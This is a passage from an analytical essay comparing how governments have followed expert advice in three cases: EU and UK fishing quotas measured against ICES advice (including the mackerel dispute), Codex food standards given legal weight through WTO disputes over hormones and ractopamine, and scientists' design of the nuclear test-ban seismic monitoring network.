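More recent figures for the UK, which left the EU in 2020, also show limited compliance. FishSec's *Joint briefing series recommendations on fishing opportunities* (2025), produced by campaign groups but based on official British reports, says that about a third of the quotas the UK negotiated for 2020, 2021 and 2022 followed ICES advice. The share rose to 40 per cent for 2023 and was still under half for 2024 and 2025. These figures cover different stocks from the EU study and do not measure how far quotas departed from the advice, so they cannot be used to tell whether that gap kept narrowing.

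Ministers seem to follow scientific advice more closely when it calls for only small changes. Carpenter and colleagues cite an earlier finding that between 1984 and 1992 compliance was good only when scientists proposed small changes. Their own data show a similar pattern across countries. For Spain and Portugal, the advice implied average cuts of 23 to 24 per cent from the previous year's quotas, and both countries received quotas 37 per cent above the advice. The advice would have let Finland's quotas rise slightly, and Finland received quotas only 10 per cent above it.

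Part of this pattern, though, comes from how the researchers measure cuts. They compare each year's advice with the previous year's quota, so if ministers exceed the advice one year, the next year's advice looks like a larger cut.

### The 2013 reform

The EU's 2013 reform of its Common Fisheries Policy legally required every stock to be fished at a rate consistent with maximum sustainable yield by 2015 where possible, and by 2020 at the latest. This gave ICES's advice more legal weight, since ministers who ignored it risked missing the deadline.

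The reform cannot explain most of the narrowing that Carpenter and colleagues found. They describe a slow movement towards the advice over 15 years, but their data end in 2015, so only the last quotas in the series came after the reform. The first results after the reform were also unimpressive. LSE's *Progress on overfishing is at risk as EU quotas continue to be* (2016) points out that, by the Commission's count, 36 stocks had quotas in line with maximum sustainable yield in both 2015 and 2016. FishSec reports that the EU also missed the 2020 deadline.

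The gap may also have narrowed because some stocks recovered. If a stock has a quota of 10,000 tonnes and advice of 8,000, and it grows enough for the advice to rise to 10,000, the gap disappears without ministers changing the quota. Fishing pressure in the north-east Atlantic has been falling since 2003, and by 2015 there were signs that some stocks were recovering. Recovery doesn't rule out influence, because earlier advice may have led to some of the cuts that helped the stocks recover.

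The average also depends heavily on a few species. Blue whiting, horse mackerel, mackerel, sprat, herring and cod accounted for about 80 per cent of the excess tonnage between 2001 and 2015, and blue whiting alone for almost a fifth. Better agreements on a couple of large stocks could have changed the EU average a lot even if most other quotas had stayed the same.

The reform also required vessels to land unwanted fish instead of throwing them overboard, which gave ministers a new reason to exceed the advice. Many vessels catch several species in the same net, so a zero quota for cod could force a boat to stop fishing for haddock as soon as it caught any cod. Officials call cod a "choke species" in this situation. The UK Government's *EU UK written record fisheries consultation 2025* gives this problem as the reason for allowing some catch of stocks for which ICES had advised none.

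The problem is real, but it also gives governments that want higher quotas a convenient argument. Still, those governments felt they had to give a reason, which is part of what it means for a body to have practical authority. The deadline may have increased that pressure, although there is only weak evidence that it brought quotas closer to the advice.

### Why mackerel went wrong

North-east Atlantic mackerel is a useful contrast because governments once followed the advice on it closely. ICES's records make it possible to compare quotas with advice before and after the countries involved stopped agreeing on a common limit:

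| | Advised catch (tonnes) | Quota (tonnes) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2004, yearly average | 617,600 | 616,000 | about 0% |
| 2016–2025, yearly average | 762,000 | 1,051,000 | 38% |
| 2026, limit agreed by four governments | 174,357 | 299,010 | 71% |

The main change was in who was fishing. Mackerel began to appear in large numbers around Iceland, whose fleet caught 363 tonnes in 2005 and more than 112,000 tonnes in 2008. The Faroe Islands increased their catch from 14,000 tonnes in 2009 to 122,000 in 2011. Since 2010 there has been no quota that all the countries accept. Each country announces its own, and the combined total has far exceeded the scientific advice. *Landing the blame* (New Economics Foundation, 2019) reports that the Marine Stewardship Council, which certifies sustainable fisheries, announced in 2019 that mackerel would lose its label.

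ICES advises on the total catch, but the countries disagree about how to divide it. A country can accept every figure in the assessment and still claim a larger share because more of the fish now live in its waters or because its fleet has caught them for longer. A country also gains little by fishing less on its own. If a country entitled to an eighth of the catch leaves 8,000 tonnes in the sea, it gives up all 8,000 now, but most of the later benefit goes to the others. It may also weaken its claim to future shares if negotiators base them partly on past catches. EU ministers mostly avoid this problem among themselves because they settled their national percentages long ago.

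In November 2025 the EU proposed limiting the 2026 mackerel catch to the 174,357 tonnes that ICES advised. Most members of the North-East Atlantic Fisheries Commission, which manages fishing in the region's international waters, rejected the proposal, as WeAreAquaculture's *Looming mackerel crisis in North-East Atlantic as fishing states reject scientific advice* reports. A month later the UK, Norway, Iceland and the Faroe Islands agreed among themselves on 299,010 tonnes, according to the UK Government's *Agreed record of fisheries consultations* (2025).

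Their figure is what ICES's normal rule would have allowed if the stock had not been below its lower limit. ICES's own working group had also supported it, according to the Pelagic Advisory Council (2026), through which the fishing industry and other interested groups advise the EU. The working group had assumed that the number of young fish joining the stock would be similar to the numbers since 2014. The group that drafted the final advice used only the years since 2017, when there were fewer young fish, and the advised catch fell from 299,010 to 174,357 tonnes.

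The council accepted the lower figure but complained that the change lacked transparency and undermined confidence in ICES. The drafting group was following new guidelines for very small stocks, which ICES had not yet published when the working group met. The dispute probably made the higher figure easier to defend, although the agreed record contains no reason for choosing it. The choice may also have looked less reckless than the 71 per cent gap between the figures suggests, because in ICES's forecast, catching 299,010 tonnes instead of 174,357 raised the chance that the stock would still be below its limit in 2027 from 50 to 57 per cent. Even with no fishing, the chance was 39 per cent.

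The agreement covered only part of the fishery. The four governments gave themselves 79.45 per cent of the total, which left about 21 per cent for the EU, Greenland and Russia, who had taken almost 29 per cent of the catch in 2024. If everyone kept to their previous share, the total would exceed even the higher limit. *Kvoteråd for pelagiske arter 2027* (2026), from Norway's marine research institute, Havforskningsinstituttet, puts the expected total catch for 2026 at about 400,000 tonnes, more than twice the advice.

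Governments have been more successful in pressuring Russia. After the fisheries commission adopted mackerel measures in June 2026, the EU, the UK and Iceland closed their ports to Russian vessels carrying more than the agreed limit, according to Perishable News' *The European Commission Welcomes NEAFC Measures on Mackerel* (2026).

For 2027 ICES advised a mackerel catch of no more than 352,938 tonnes, about double its previous figure. It now estimated the spawning stock at 3.2 million tonnes, just above the limit. Lecourrier.vn's *Maquereau : les scientifiques recommandent une baisse des captures de 11%* (2026) notes that even the advised catch would be 11 per cent lower than the 2026 catch. The Norwegian institute estimates a 33 per cent risk that the stock will fall below its limit again in 2028. The coastal states planned to negotiate the 2027 quota in October 2026 but do not appear to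 have announced an agreed figure by early December.

ICES had forecast only 2.78 million tonnes of spawning mackerel in 2026, even if nobody caught any that year. Most of the stock's unexpected improvement must therefore have come from something other than the 2026 quota, such as more young fish than scientists had assumed or a revised estimate of the stock. This casts doubt on the claim by Ian Gatt, who chairs a group representing Scotland's mackerel industry, that the recovery "vindicates the decision-making process" behind the quota (Strong, 2026, *Industry welcomes mackerel stock increase*).

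### What the gap does not measure

Governments can influence the advice before they decide whether to follow it. ICES answers the questions they ask, sometimes using rules they have chosen. For North Sea herring, ICES (2026) advised a catch of up to 396,680 tonnes in 2027 by applying a long-term strategy that the EU, Norway and the UK had agreed. If they set that quota, it will match the advice, but they will partly be following their own rule. This may be a good arrangement, since they commit to the rule before they know what figure it will produce. The four governments in the mackerel agreement asked ICES to test what would happen if they always caught 10, 20 or 30 per cent more than advised. If ICES found one of these options safe, the governments could exceed the usual advice and still say they were following the science.

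The advice can also change after the quota is set. The New Economics Foundation reported in 2019 that the mackerel quota was twice the advised level. ICES's records now show a gap of only 12 per cent for that year, mainly because ICES later raised its advice.

Quotas also differ from catches. O'Leary and colleagues simulated how quotas set above scientific advice would affect fish stocks and concluded that they greatly increased the risk of collapse. Cook, Needle and Fernandes (2012), in *Comment on "Fisheries mismanagement"*, found errors in the model and objected that it assumed fleets would catch their full quotas. In their figures for 1989 to 2010, catches were below the quota for eight of ten major stocks around Britain. They concluded that setting quotas above the advice had not increased catches.

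That conclusion goes too far. On average, catches in their list were 17 per cent below the quota, so a quota 33 per cent above the advice would still mean a catch about 10 per cent above the advice. The comparison is rough because the two papers cover different stocks and years. Catches can also exceed quotas. Between 2000 and 2004, mackerel quotas matched the advice almost exactly, but fleets caught about 14 per cent more than ICES advised.

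Even a gap of zero does not prove influence, because ministers might have set the same quota without the advice. When scientists say a stock has grown, ministers who raise the quota may only be doing what their fishing industry wanted anyway. Advice to make a painful cut is a better test, but in those cases the gap can understate influence. For mackerel, the gap more than doubled between 2025 and 2026, even though the expected catch fell from about 755,000 to 400,000 tonnes, which was roughly 60 per cent of the cut that ICES had advised. Some of that reduction might have happened without ICES, since fleets notice when fish become scarce, but it is hard to see why rival governments would otherwise have cut so much in a single year.

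## Food safety: voluntary standards given legal weight by trade rules

A government can face legal consequences for setting food safety rules stricter than an international standard, even though the standard is voluntary. Such consequences are rare for governments that set fishing quotas above ICES's advice.

The standards come from the Codex Alimentarius Commission, usually called Codex. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) and World Health Organization (WHO) founded it in 1963 to protect consumers' health and ensure fair practices in the food trade. *Changing the Codex* (Veggeland and Borgen, 2002) counted 163 member states, more than 200 standards for particular foods, and limits for about 200 pesticides.

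### Who assesses the evidence

Codex leaves the scientific assessment to independent experts convened by FAO and WHO. One committee covers additives, contaminants and residues of veterinary drugs, and a separate group covers pesticides. A limit for a veterinary drug goes through roughly these steps:

1. Governments put the drug on a priority list.
2. The expert committee estimates an acceptable daily intake, the amount a person could eat every day for life without appreciable risk. It then recommends a maximum residue limit for meat that keeps people below that amount.
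3. Governments comment on the draft limit in several rounds.
4. The full Commission adopts the limit, normally by consensus. If members cannot agree, a simple majority is enough.

At a limit of 10 parts per billion, for example, 300 grams of pork can contain at most 3 micrograms of the drug, which the experts can compare with the acceptable intake. At two meetings around 1990, they considered 18 veterinary drugs and gave only ten of them both an acceptable intake and a recommended limit.

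Before 1995, each government decided whether to accept a Codex standard, and few reported doing so. The Codex Alimentarius Commission had 138 members, but its written summary of recent acceptances (1991) was based on replies from five countries about food standards and eight about pesticide limits. Some governments may have used the standards without reporting it. With so little at stake, delegates could be polite about standards they disliked. Veggeland and Borgen describe a "gentleman's club" in which a member would let such a standard pass with no intention of applying it.

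### What changed in 1995

The World Trade Organization (WTO) began work in January 1995, with a new agreement on food safety and on animal and plant health. Its negotiators wanted to stop governments from protecting their farmers with rules that only pretended to protect health. To tell the two apart they needed an outside reference point, and for food safety they chose Codex. Article 3 of the WTO's *Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures* contains the main rules:

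- **Article 3.1:** members must base their measures on international standards where these exist.
- **Article 3.2:** if a measure conforms to an international standard, the WTO presumes that it is lawful.
- **Article 3.3:** members may be stricter if they have a scientific justification, or if the measure follows from the level of protection they have chosen under Article 5, which requires a risk assessment.

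Article 5 also allows provisional measures when the evidence is insufficient, but the government then has to look for more evidence and review the measure within a reasonable time.

Suppose a country is deciding how to regulate a drug in imported pork, and Codex has set a limit of 10 parts per billion. If the country adopts the same limit, exporters will find it hard to challenge. If it bans the drug, an exporting country can demand an explanation and then complain to the WTO, whose judges will ask for the risk assessment behind the ban. If the importing country loses and keeps the ban anyway, the exporter may get permission to raise tariffs on its goods. Codex has not ordered the country to do anything, but a ban now needs evidence and may be expensive. Under the earlier trade rules, a government could usually avoid these consequences. When the United States complained about a European ban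 on hormones in 1987, the European Community blocked the creation of a panel of technical experts.

Codex standards gain legal weight through a second treaty. Codex members vote on a standard in one organisation and face its legal consequences in another, whereas the parties to the Montreal Protocol receive the panels' advice and adopt the adjustments themselves. A country that voted against a Codex standard, or never accepted it, still has to take it into account at the WTO. In 2005 Codex dropped its procedure for individual acceptance. Thomas (2006), in *The Impacts and Implications of Post-1995 Linkages Between the Codex Alimentarius Commission*, attributes this to the WTO having made the procedure redundant.

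### Hormones in beef

Many American farmers give cattle hormones to make them grow faster. In the late 1970s, some Europeans blamed meat containing sex hormones for early puberty in children. American agencies found no proof that growth hormones were responsible, but European consumers remained worried. The European Community, the forerunner of the EU, also already had costly beef surpluses, and in 1985 its ministers decided to ban the use of hormones for growth. Resources' *Implications of the Hormone Controversy for International Food Safety Standards*, written in 1991, reports that the United States saw the ban as trade protection.

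Codex members first voted on residue limits for four of the hormones in 1991. The expert committee had found the hormones safe under specified conditions of use. The Community did not dispute this, but it objected in principle to limits for substances it had banned. Members rejected the limits by 27 votes to 12, with nine abstentions.

Codex members voted again in 1995, after the WTO agreement had taken effect, this time on limits for five hormones. Spain, speaking for the EU countries, proposed waiting for a scientific conference later that year, and lost by 31 votes to 28. The United States then asked for a secret ballot, and the limits passed by 33 votes to 29, with seven abstentions. According to the Codex Alimentarius Commission's report of the session, the European observer complained that a secret vote contradicted the members' promise of more transparency and cast doubt on the value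 of Codex standards.

European governments did not change their policy. That October a British minister told Parliament that Codex limits did not bind Codex members and that the Community's ban also covered imports (Hansard, 1995).

The United States and Canada took the ban to the WTO in 1996. A panel ruled against the EU in August 1997 because the ban did not rest on a risk assessment, was inconsistent with how the EU treated other substances that posed the same risk, and was not based on the Codex standards, which the panel considered mandatory. In January 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body reversed two of these three conclusions, according to a summary published by the University of Reading. It held that a measure can be based on a standard without conforming to it. The EU still lost because the ban was not rationally related to a risk assessment, according to the American Society of International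 Law's *Hormone Ban in Dispute Again*.

Codex's 1995 vote was therefore probably not decisive. The duty to assess risks applies whether or not Codex has set a standard, and the ruling also covered a sixth hormone, for which Codex had no standard. The expert committee's work may have mattered more than the vote. The panel thought the committee's 1988 and 1989 reports appeared to meet the minimum requirements for a risk assessment. It gave little weight to general studies of hormones and cancer, because they did not examine residues as small as those in treated meat. The WTO's report of the appeal shows that the Appellate Body did not think this distorted the evidence. But the Appellate Body allowed governments to consider the risk that farmers would misuse the hormones, a risk the panel had excluded.

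The EU kept its ban. In July 1999 the two complainants retaliated by raising duties on European goods. The United States targeted goods worth $116.8 million a year and Canada goods worth C$11.3 million, matching the trade each had lost. The EU later defended the ban with new scientific work, which the United States considered inadequate. In 2008 a mixed WTO ruling allowed the United States to keep its duties and the EU to keep its ban.

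The two sides settled in May 2009. *The U.S.-EU Beef Hormone Dispute* (Congressional Research Service, 2012) reports that the EU agreed to admit a quota of beef from untreated cattle without duty, and that the United States announced the end of its extra duties in May 2011. The US Trade Representative's *Measures concerning meat and meat products (hormones)* still lists the case as pending. Under the trade rules, the EU faced extra duties over its ban and repeatedly had to defend it with evidence, but the rules did not make it accept beef from hormone-treated cattle.

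### The ractopamine vote

Ractopamine is a feed additive that makes pigs and cattle leaner. The expert committee had assessed it several times and found the proposed limits safe. According to *Codex focus on science in ractopamine debate* (2012), a newspaper report, 27 countries allowed ractopamine residues in meat. Codex members nevertheless failed to adopt limits in 2011, and American officials complained that politics had interfered.

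Exporters wanted the limits partly because a Codex standard would make it easier to challenge bans in places such as China and the EU, as Food Safety News' *Codex Adopts Ractopamine Limits for Beef and Pork* points out. In Rome in July 2012, Ghana asked for a vote, and the EU, whose observer had condemned secret ballots in 1995, requested one. According to the American delegation's report, USDA's *Delegate's Report, 35th Session of the Codex Alimentarius Commission* (2012), members voted 92 to 41 to use a secret ballot, 68 to 64 to go ahead with a decision, and 69 to 67, with seven abstentions, to adopt the limits.

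The ballot was secret, so only public statements show where countries stood. The United States, Brazil, Costa Rica, Ghana and the Philippines were among those in favour of the limits, which The Cattle Site's *Codex Adopts Ractopamine Residue Levels for Beef* (2012) gives as 10 parts per billion for beef and pork. It reports that supporters wanted to show that Codex decides on the basis of science. The EU opposed the limits, and China, Russia and India also opposed the use of ractopamine. The American delegation thought its opponents were mainly concerned about consumer opinion, but eFeedLink's *EU against international limit on ractopamine* (2012) reports that the EU also cited possible risks to health. The EU and eight other countries formally recorded reservations.

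The EU again kept its ban. That October, its agriculture ministers deplored the decision and confirmed that imports of treated meat remained illegal, as Agence Europe's *Council concerned at authorisation for Ractopamine* (2012) reports.

The vote seems to have had more effect in Taiwan, where opposition parties had wanted to wait for Codex before changing a ban on ractopamine residues. Almost immediately after the vote, a cabinet spokesman urged them to reconsider, using the new standard as a reference (Shih, 2012, *Opposition urged to change stance on US beef imports*). Taiwan's parliament eased the ban for beef later that month. The cabinet already wanted this change and the United States was pressing for it. The vote may only have removed a reason for delay, but Taiwanese politicians had still thought a voluntary body's advice worth waiting for.

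### Did Codex become more political?

Veggeland and Borgen compared pre-1995 and post-1995 meetings of the Codex committee that sets general principles. They attended the 2001 meeting as observers with the Norwegian delegation.

| | 1989 | 1992 | 2000 | 2001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries | 23 | 19 | 54 | 57 |
| Delegates | 62 | 58 | 193 | 193 |
| Diplomats and officials from trade, industry, finance or foreign ministries | 10 | 10 | 32 | 41 |
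| Their share of delegates | 16% | 17% | 17% | 21% |

Attendance roughly tripled, which is good evidence that governments took the committee more seriously. The evidence that diplomats displaced scientists is weaker. Veggeland and Borgen write that trade officials and diplomats had become the majority of delegates, but by their own count these officials made up about a fifth of delegates, a slightly larger share than before.

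Delegates' arguments are more telling, because they matched the positions their side had taken at the WTO. In 2001 the committee debated how far governments may act on precaution when evidence is incomplete, and whether they may consider matters such as animal welfare. The United States and a group of agricultural exporters that coordinated its positions in advance wanted narrow rules, while the EU wanted broader ones. But Veggeland and Borgen chose these issues because they were controversial, so the debates may not be typical of Codex.

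The hormone votes also suggest that members became less willing to let a standard pass. In 1991 Finland, Norway and Sweden voted for the hormone limits although they did not allow their own farmers to use hormones for growth. In 1995 all three voted to postpone the decision. Finland and Sweden had just joined the EU, which may explain their change, but Norway had not. China, Indonesia and four other countries moved the other way, opposing the limits in 1991 but voting against postponement in 1995. These comparisons are rough, because a country could vote to wait for a conference without opposing the limits.

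Codex was already political before its standards gained legal weight in 1995. In 1991, its members rejected the experts' advice on hormones. But that vote is weak evidence of how Codex behaved without legal weight, because trade negotiators had already named Codex in a draft of the new agreement and delegates mentioned the negotiations in the debate.

Most of Codex's work has stayed uncontroversial. At the session where members split over ractopamine, they also adopted more than 270 pesticide limits and more than 150 provisions on food additives. The bitter votes have mostly concerned a few drugs that make animals grow faster or produce more, which large exporters use and large importers ban. Legal weight probably made Codex more political, but mainly where a standard could help one member challenge another's ban.

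### Influence at the price of agreement

The link to trade law may have given Codex influence it had lacked. Pereira, in *Why Would International Administrative Activity Be Any Less Legitimate?*, argues that Codex standards take away national regulators' discretion even though they are not binding. This overstates the effect on the EU, which kept both its bans, but it may be about right for governments that cannot afford a long dispute. Thomas thinks the link could eventually strengthen Codex's legitimacy and raise food safety standards worldwide. Governments pay for their own delegates, so the rise in attendance suggests they expect the standards to matter.

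The less favourable reading is that the link to trade rules made agreement harder. Thomas finds that members delay drafts at the comment stages, or stop Codex from setting up committees on subjects they would rather avoid. In 1995 members voted 33 to 31 to postpone limits for bovine somatotropin, a hormone that makes cows produce more milk, and they had still not adopted any by 2012. Burkard (2012) warns in *The Ractopamine Dispute in the Codex Alimentarius Commission* that majority voting may undermine the legitimacy of Codex and the universality of its standards.

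Members have also argued over whether experts should examine a drug at all. In 2012 the EU and others opposed an assessment of zilpaterol, another growth promoter, arguing that the work would be wasted because the EU would block any limit. As in the climate panel's timetable dispute, the argument was partly about whether governments would have the evidence when they had to decide. FAO's legal adviser said that the drug met the usual criteria, and members put it on the list. *Codex Commission (CAC44)*, by the campaign group Baby Milk Action, reports that members still could not reach consensus on a limit in 2021.

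The system also favours countries that can send experts. The WTO agreement requires members to take a full part in Codex, but only "within the limits of their resources". The United States sent 24 people to the 2012 session, eight of them from outside government, while the average delegation had about three. Critics such as the environmental law group Earthjustice argue that food companies have far more influence over Codex than consumers do (*European Ban on Hormone-Treated Beef Violates World Trade Organization*).

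Each country has one vote, so a large delegation does not guarantee victory. The EU lost the votes on hormones and ractopamine despite having plenty of scientists, and developing countries that export food helped to defeat it. Expertise probably matters more before the vote, when members draft the standards, and afterwards, when a government has to defend a stricter rule. A small country without its own toxicologists can adopt a Codex limit at almost no cost but would struggle to produce the risk assessment needed to justify a ban.

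## Nuclear test ban: technical experts from rival states

During the Cold War, American and Soviet leaders each feared that the other side would gain an advantage by secretly violating a ban on nuclear tests. A ban was worth having only if each side could detect the other's cheating, so both governments asked scientists whether that was possible. The scientists' work eventually became the design of a worldwide monitoring network, which now works well, although the treaty it serves is still not in force.

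### What the experts agreed in 1958

From 1946 the United States insisted that any arms agreement needed a working system of controls, while the Soviet Union wanted the ban first. Barth's *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* recounts that Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev at first refused to send scientists to technical talks because he thought they were a delaying tactic and that experts could not solve political problems. President Eisenhower would not open political talks until scientists had agreed on monitoring, and Khrushchev gave way in May 1958.

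Experts from four Western and four Eastern countries met in Geneva that July and August. They generally agreed that sound waves, radio signals and radioactive debris would reveal tests in the air. Underground tests were harder to detect, because a deep enough explosion releases no debris and can be detected only by its seismic waves. The experts had data from only one such test, an American explosion of 1.7 kilotons (equal to 1,700 tonnes of TNT) in September 1957.

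They nevertheless concluded that "a workable and effective control system" was technically feasible. It would need 160 to 170 posts on land and about ten on ships, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Geneva Report*. The CIA's *Policing Nuclear Test Ban* reports that the network was expected to identify at least 90 per cent of five-kiloton seismic disturbances and locate them to within about five miles. Inspectors would have to visit the sites of those it could not identify. Console's *The GSE Story* (2025) reports that the Soviet side expected about 20 such cases a year and the American side about 100.

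### How new data split them

Diplomats opened test-ban negotiations on 31 October 1958. That same month the United States completed a series of tests that included seven underground explosions, five of which produced strong seismic waves. American seismologists concluded from these that small explosions were considerably harder to detect and identify than the Geneva experts had thought. Soviet diplomats refused for months to consider the new data. When the two sides' scientists finally met again in November 1959, they could not agree on how strong a seismic signal an explosion of a given size produces:

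American formula: magnitude = 3.65 + log Y

Soviet formula: magnitude = 4.2 + ⅔ log Y

Here Y is the size of the explosion in kilotons. The formulas agree at about 45 kilotons but diverge for small explosions, which a cheating state would be most likely to try. For one kiloton, the American formula gives a magnitude of 3.65 and the Soviet formula gives 4.2. Weak earthquakes are much more common than strong ones, so this gap greatly affected estimates of how many earthquakes a year would be stronger than a one-kiloton explosion. The Americans estimated 25,000, while the Soviet scientists' final figure was 3,000. The 1958 conference had assumed 10,000.

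Much of the disagreement came from decisions about which measurements to trust. The Soviet seismologist Yurii Riznichenko left out two Californian stations with unusually low readings and every station between 1,100 and 2,500 kilometres from an explosion, while the Americans kept them all. *Seismograph diplomacy* explains that the two sides also argued about whether the American seismographs met the standard agreed in 1958, and that instruments around the world differed so much that their records were hard to compare.

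Physicists at Rand calculated that setting off a bomb in a large underground cavity could weaken its seismic signal by a factor of up to 300, so a 300-kiloton explosion might look like a one-kiloton explosion. Soviet scientists dismissed this as speculation.

Every scientist's position matched his nationality, but the scientists do not appear to have been simply arguing for their governments. Barth found no evidence that the Soviet scientists disbelieved their own arguments, and the American delegation was not instructed to disagree. The American physicists Albert Latter, who opposed a test ban, and Hans Bethe, who supported one, both defended the cavity theory. The evidence was probably thin enough to support either reading. The Americans worried about missing a secret test, while the Soviet delegation wanted to save the 1958 agreement. In Haas's terms, the two sides were not yet an epistemic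 community because they did not share standards for judging evidence.

Better equipment might have narrowed the gap, though the 1958 network was never built. The State Department's *Report of the Panel on Seismic Improvement* proposed putting about 100 seismometers at each post instead of ten, to make signals stand out from background noise 1.5 to 2.5 times more clearly.

The 1963 treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater, but not underground, partly because the seismologists had failed to agree.

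### A group with a narrow task

Scientists continued to meet occasionally in Geneva. After a 1973 meeting, two young Swedish researchers, Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson, decided that one-off meetings would not produce concrete results and that experts needed a permanent group with a clear mandate. Sweden proposed one. The forum now called the Conference on Disarmament, where governments negotiate arms treaties, set up the Group of Scientific Experts on 22 July 1976.

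According to the Conference on Disarmament (1984), the group's task was to report on cooperative ways to detect and identify seismic events, to help verify a possible test ban. It was to describe a network of stations, a way of exchanging their data, and centres to process it. The group had no mandate to negotiate a ban or say whether one was desirable.

Governments appointed the experts, mostly seismologists. The first four sessions brought together people from 27 countries, including the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, India, Pakistan and both German states. The group adopted its reports by consensus.

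Members of the group avoided politically sensitive questions at their February 1977 session. In a confidential Canadian account, *Report of the Second Meeting of the Ad Hoc Group*, Basham (1977) writes that several delegations, above all the American one, did not want the group to discuss how to estimate the size of an explosion, so the group moved the subject to an appendix. Members also disagreed about how much an international centre should do. Under a British proposal, it would do little more than locate events and pass on data, while the Finns and Norwegians seemed to want a "super data centre" that would verify the ban itself. The Soviet expert made clear that if his country hosted a centre, identifying explosions would remain a national matter, and the Americans were expected to take the same view.

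Some experts also manoeuvred over data. An American expert suggested, half seriously, that everyone send copies of their seismograms to Basham for a standard analysis, hoping to obtain Soviet ones. The Soviet expert replied that this would be too much work for Basham.

Leaving the final judgement to governments made cooperation possible. The new group had to agree only on how to collect and share data, whereas the scientists in 1959 had tried to agree on what the data meant for a ban. Countries could also offer a station for the network without committing to take part. A government that opposed a ban could therefore join the work without making any concessions.

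This mattered because the political talks went badly. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union negotiated from 1977 to 1980 without reaching a treaty, and full negotiations in Geneva began only in 1994. *Defining a Group of Scientific Experts for Disarmament Verification* (2019) credits the group with helping to keep the idea of a ban alive when there was "little or no political appetite" for one. The CTBTO, which now runs the monitoring network, says much the same. Both sources are sympathetic to the group, and it is hard to know whether the idea would have died without it. The technical work may also have let some governments look cooperative while they refused to negotiate.

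### How to tell an explosion from an earthquake

In most earthquakes, two blocks of rock slide past each other along a fault. An explosion pushes the rock outwards in all directions. This difference affects the waves that reach distant stations.

Seismic compression waves travel through the Earth's interior, while surface waves travel along the ground. An explosion usually produces much weaker surface waves than an earthquake with equally strong compression waves, so seismologists calculate a separate magnitude for each type of wave and compare the two. They can also check the direction in which the ground first moves. It should move away from the source at every station after an explosion, but an earthquake pushes the ground away in some directions and pulls it toward the source in others.

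Depth is another clue, since many earthquakes start far deeper than anyone could place a bomb. Some of the waves travel up from the source and bounce off the surface, so they reach the station after the direct waves. The delay is roughly ten seconds for a source 30 kilometres down and less than a second for a source one kilometre down.

A single seismic station cannot monitor nuclear tests well. Seismologists locate an event by comparing when its waves reach different stations, and the result can be badly wrong if all the stations lie on the same side of it. Weak signals may also be detectable only at a few quiet or nearby sites. A network therefore needs stations in many countries, including some with no nuclear weapons and little interest in the dispute. In 1984 the group reported that most high-quality stations were still in the northern hemisphere and asked for more in Africa and South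 America. Sharing data also gave smaller countries a way to check American and Soviet claims for themselves.

### Three large trials

The group tested its ideas in three worldwide trials, mostly using natural earthquakes:

| | 1984 | 1991 | 1995 onwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main period | 15 October to 14 December | 22 April to 9 June | from 1 January 1995 |
| Countries | 37 | 34 | 60 |
| Stations | 75 | 60 | 43 primary, 90 auxiliary |
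| International data centres | 3 | 4 | 1 |

In the first trial, countries sent basic measurements, such as the arrival time and strength of each signal, over the network that weather services use to exchange data. The Conference on Disarmament's *Quatrième rapport à la Conférence du désarmement du Groupe spécial d'experts scientifiques* (1986) notes that the stations were very unevenly spread. As a result, the trial did not test some of the communication links that a real system would need.

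By 1991 countries could also send the full recordings. Centres in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Washington processed the data, but only about 40 per cent of the events in the final lists came up at all four, according to the Conference on Disarmament (1991). The centres left more than half of the reported signals unmatched to any event, and the final lists were generally a day or two late. According to the same report, the group had not yet addressed how to identify the source of a seismic event, although it considered this crucial for governments. The word "identify" had been in the group's full name for 15 years, but its narrow approach had left this work undone.

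The third trial used a single centre, in Arlington, near Washington, probably in part because of the differences in 1991, since four centres with four lists could easily have revived the arguments of 1959. The Conference on Disarmament's *Rapport du Groupe spécial d'experts scientifiques à la Conférence du désarmement* (1996) concluded after a year and a half that one centre could collect and analyse the expected volume of data on time. It also found that the network detected events much better in some regions than in others, and recommended procedures to confirm that data were authentic.

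### From the trial to the treaty

Governments negotiated the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty while the third trial was running. The talks in Geneva required consensus, which India blocked in August 1996. Supporters then took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by a vote on 10 September (IPPNW, *30 years later*, 2026).

The experts clearly influenced the treaty. Their design for the third trial called for about 50 primary stations, 100 to 150 auxiliary ones and a single data centre, and the treaty provides for 50 primary and 120 auxiliary seismic stations and one centre. By August 1996, 32 of the treaty's primary seismic stations and 38 of its auxiliary ones were already taking part in the trial. Engineers later moved the trial centre's software to Vienna, where the treaty's organisation is based. Many of the experts went on to work for that organisation or represent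 their countries there, much as industry experts on the ozone technology panel helped to carry out their own advice.

The negotiations began after the Cold War had ended and the Soviet Union and the United States had stopped testing, in 1991 and 1992 respectively. The experts did not bring the talks about, but their main contribution was a tested verification design that negotiators could use once governments wanted a treaty. Without it, the talks would probably have taken longer or produced weaker verification.

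### The network and the North Korean tests

The full system will have 337 facilities, of which more than 300 are in place. It will include 170 seismic stations, 11 stations that detect sound in the oceans, 60 that detect very low-frequency sound in the air, 80 that detect radioactive particles, and 16 supporting laboratories.

North Korea tested six nuclear devices between 2006 and 2017, and the seismic network detected all of them. The first was probably smaller than one kiloton, but more than 20 stations recorded it even though the network was far from complete. That is much better than the American experts of 1959 would have expected. Two weeks after the first test, a station in northern Canada picked up radioactive xenon consistent with it. The network found no radioactive traces of the larger test in 2009. Seismic waves can show that an explosion took place but not that it was nuclear,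 so scientists cannot be completely certain without debris.

North Korea announced these tests itself, which makes them good evidence of what the network can detect but weak evidence of its influence. Governments would have known about them anyway, and detection did not stop North Korea from carrying out more.

### Why a verifiable ban is still not in force

The treaty takes effect only when all 44 named countries with nuclear technology have ratified it. The US Senate rejected it in October 1999 by 51 votes to 48, when approval required a two-thirds majority. According to Corden, the senators' main concerns were whether the treaty was effectively verifiable, whether cheating could escape detection, whether the United States could maintain its weapons without tests, and whether the treaty served US security. Seismologists could help with the first two. The Clinton administration asked the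 National Academy of Sciences to review the technical issues, but by the time its study came out in 2002, George W. Bush was president, and his administration did not ask the Senate to reconsider.

The experts had shown that a ban could be monitored, which removed one objection to the treaty, but their advice could not make governments want a ban. A better monitoring network gave senators no reason to support the treaty if they thought the country might need to test again.

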